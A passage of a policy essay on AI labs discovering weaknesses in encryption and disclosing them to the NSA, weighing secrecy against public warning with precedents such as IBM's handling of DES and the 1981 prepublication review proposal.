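A pause would also stop research that helps defenders learn which encryption methods are safe to switch to. Three of Anthropic's four lattice papers raised its confidence in "unstructured" lattices, a slower but more conservative design. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break encryption, because nothing else would make anyone trust it more. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at attacking new encryption methods, because the world is choosing them now (quoted in Willison, 2026).

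A pause at two labs also wouldn't stop anyone else. The main result of *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) came from a conversation in July between its author and GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model. The algorithm solves a problem related to lattice encryption, but it isn't an attack on that encryption because it needs more quantum states than anyone knows how to produce from an encrypted message. Still, one person found it with a commercial model, and the NSA can't ask everyone with access to one to stop.

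The arrangement would also leave the NSA in an unusually strong position. The agency would hear first about every new weakness the two labs found while continuing its own secret research, and few outsiders could correct its mistakes. A lab could agree to the small team and still insist that CISA and a few cleared cryptographers outside the agency see the results.

### IBM's silence and the 1981 proposal

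IBM once kept a code-breaking method secret after talking to the NSA. In the early 1970s the company designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. By 1974 IBM's team had discovered differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and uses the differences in the output to work out the key. The team designed DES to resist the method. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, explained in IBM's research journal that publishing the method earlier would have exposed many other ciphers to attack and reduced America's lead over other countries.

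The silence protected people who used DES, which was already strong against the method, but not people who used ciphers whose designers hadn't heard of it. One such cipher, FEAL, which Japanese researchers published in 1987, turned out to be badly vulnerable. The silence also led critics to fear that the NSA had hidden a back door in certain tables inside DES, because nobody would explain how IBM had chosen them. The tables actually made the cipher stronger against the method.

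IBM's example does little to justify a long silence now. IBM could strengthen DES before anyone used it, whereas the algorithms in the 2026 case are already running in browsers, phones or hospital equipment. Outsiders also took about 16 years to rediscover differential cryptanalysis, without AI models to help them.

The other precedent is closer to what the NSA reportedly asked for. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, worried in the late 1970s that academic papers on cryptography would help foreign governments. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed that researchers voluntarily send such papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, a committee that included outsiders would advise on disputes, and the author would make the final decision. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented, partly because he thought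 restraints would discourage research that civilians needed to protect their own data. The government had put a secrecy order on his own patent application in 1978 and lifted it after protests. Some researchers did submit papers to the NSA.

Under the 1981 plan, researchers finished their work and the NSA objected to particular passages. The reported 2026 request would stop the work itself, so nobody would know what it might have found. The request also has no known appeals committee or end date. It is harder for a company to refuse than it was for a professor, because the company may want government contracts and has seen how the Pentagon treated Anthropic.

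### The case for what the labs and the agencies did

The labs told the government about a danger that no single company could repair, and the government told the public that the danger exists. The lab in the hospital example should act similarly when a repair takes years, by warning people early and keeping the working method secret.

The advice is also useful without the secret, because a hospital that moves to post-quantum encryption replaces RSA and elliptic curves together and doesn't need to know which one is weak. Cloudflare has already responded by moving the completion date for its own migration from 2029 to the end of 2027, according to Cornelißen. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and that most people will get it through automatic updates.

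If the discovery helps the NSA read foreign messages, the agency will also lose intelligence whenever a foreign ministry upgrades its encryption in response to the warning. The NSA kept EternalBlue secret for more than five years, so warning the public this time counts in its favour. It's hard to say how much, because the agency may have expected the news to leak anyway.

The labs could hardly have left the NSA out, because few people outside agencies like it could assess a new attack on a widely used algorithm in secret, and CISA would probably have asked the NSA for help.

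### The case against

Sharing a way to break encryption with this agency was a problem because the agency's own work includes breaking codes. Nothing public shows whether officials put the discovery through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or whether the labs asked for any limit on its use. Such a limit would be nearly impossible to enforce, because a lab can't take back a mathematical idea or see who uses it. The agency may also hold years of recorded foreign traffic that it can use the idea to decrypt, and switching to new encryption won't protect messages it has already collected. The main safeguard available to the labs was therefore to make sure that defenders learned of the discovery quickly, and the public can't tell whether the labs insisted on that.

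The public also can't check the official assessment. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the joint statement doesn't identify the affected systems. Britain's confirmation helps, but the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which also breaks codes. Whitehouse called the discovery "valid" without saying whether British experts had tested it themselves, and he referred questions about its origin to the NSA, as originator control would require. On 30 November two Democratic members of Congress, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked for a classified briefing with the labs and several agencies, so at least those two seem not to have had a full account.

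Cryptographers have a particular reason to want proof. The NSA once promoted a random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST withdrew in 2014 after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a back door in it. The NSA is probably not doing the same with ML-KEM, though it is telling everyone to adopt it in a hurry, days after Anthropic lowered its confidence in the lattice mathematics behind it. NIST chose ML-KEM in an open international competition, and the independent review group also recommends continuing the migration. Companies that stopped would stay on RSA and similar methods, which a much less powerful quantum computer could break, as Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, pointed out in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. For anyone who distrusts either the NSA or lattices, the review group also makes a good recommendation to use hybrids, which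 combine two kinds of encryption so that an attacker has to break both.

The secret may also not last until the migration is finished. American agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until the end of 2031 to replace those systems' signatures, and until 2035 for most of the rest. Suppose the average wait before someone else finds the weakness is five years, and the risk is the same every day. The chance that it stays secret until the end of 2030 is then e^(−4.1/5), or about 44%. If the average wait is four months, like the lag between closed and open models, the chance is practically zero. Both waits are assumptions, and a mathematical weakness may be much harder to rediscover than a software flaw. But officials shouldn't plan as if the details will stay secret until everyone has migrated.

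Under the decision rule used earlier, the general warning was clearly right. Withholding the method for now is probably right too, because publishing it today would help attackers more than it would help a hospital that already knows it has to migrate. Withholding the names of the affected algorithms from the companies doing the repairs is harder to defend, because those companies have to decide which systems to fix first. The names would tell attackers where to look, so officials could start by giving them to a few cleared engineers at each company. Officials could also ask cleared members of the review group to test the assessment and publish only whether they agree with it. The labs are in a good position to press for both steps because they made the discoveries, and they could set a date to reconsider with the agencies what else to publish.
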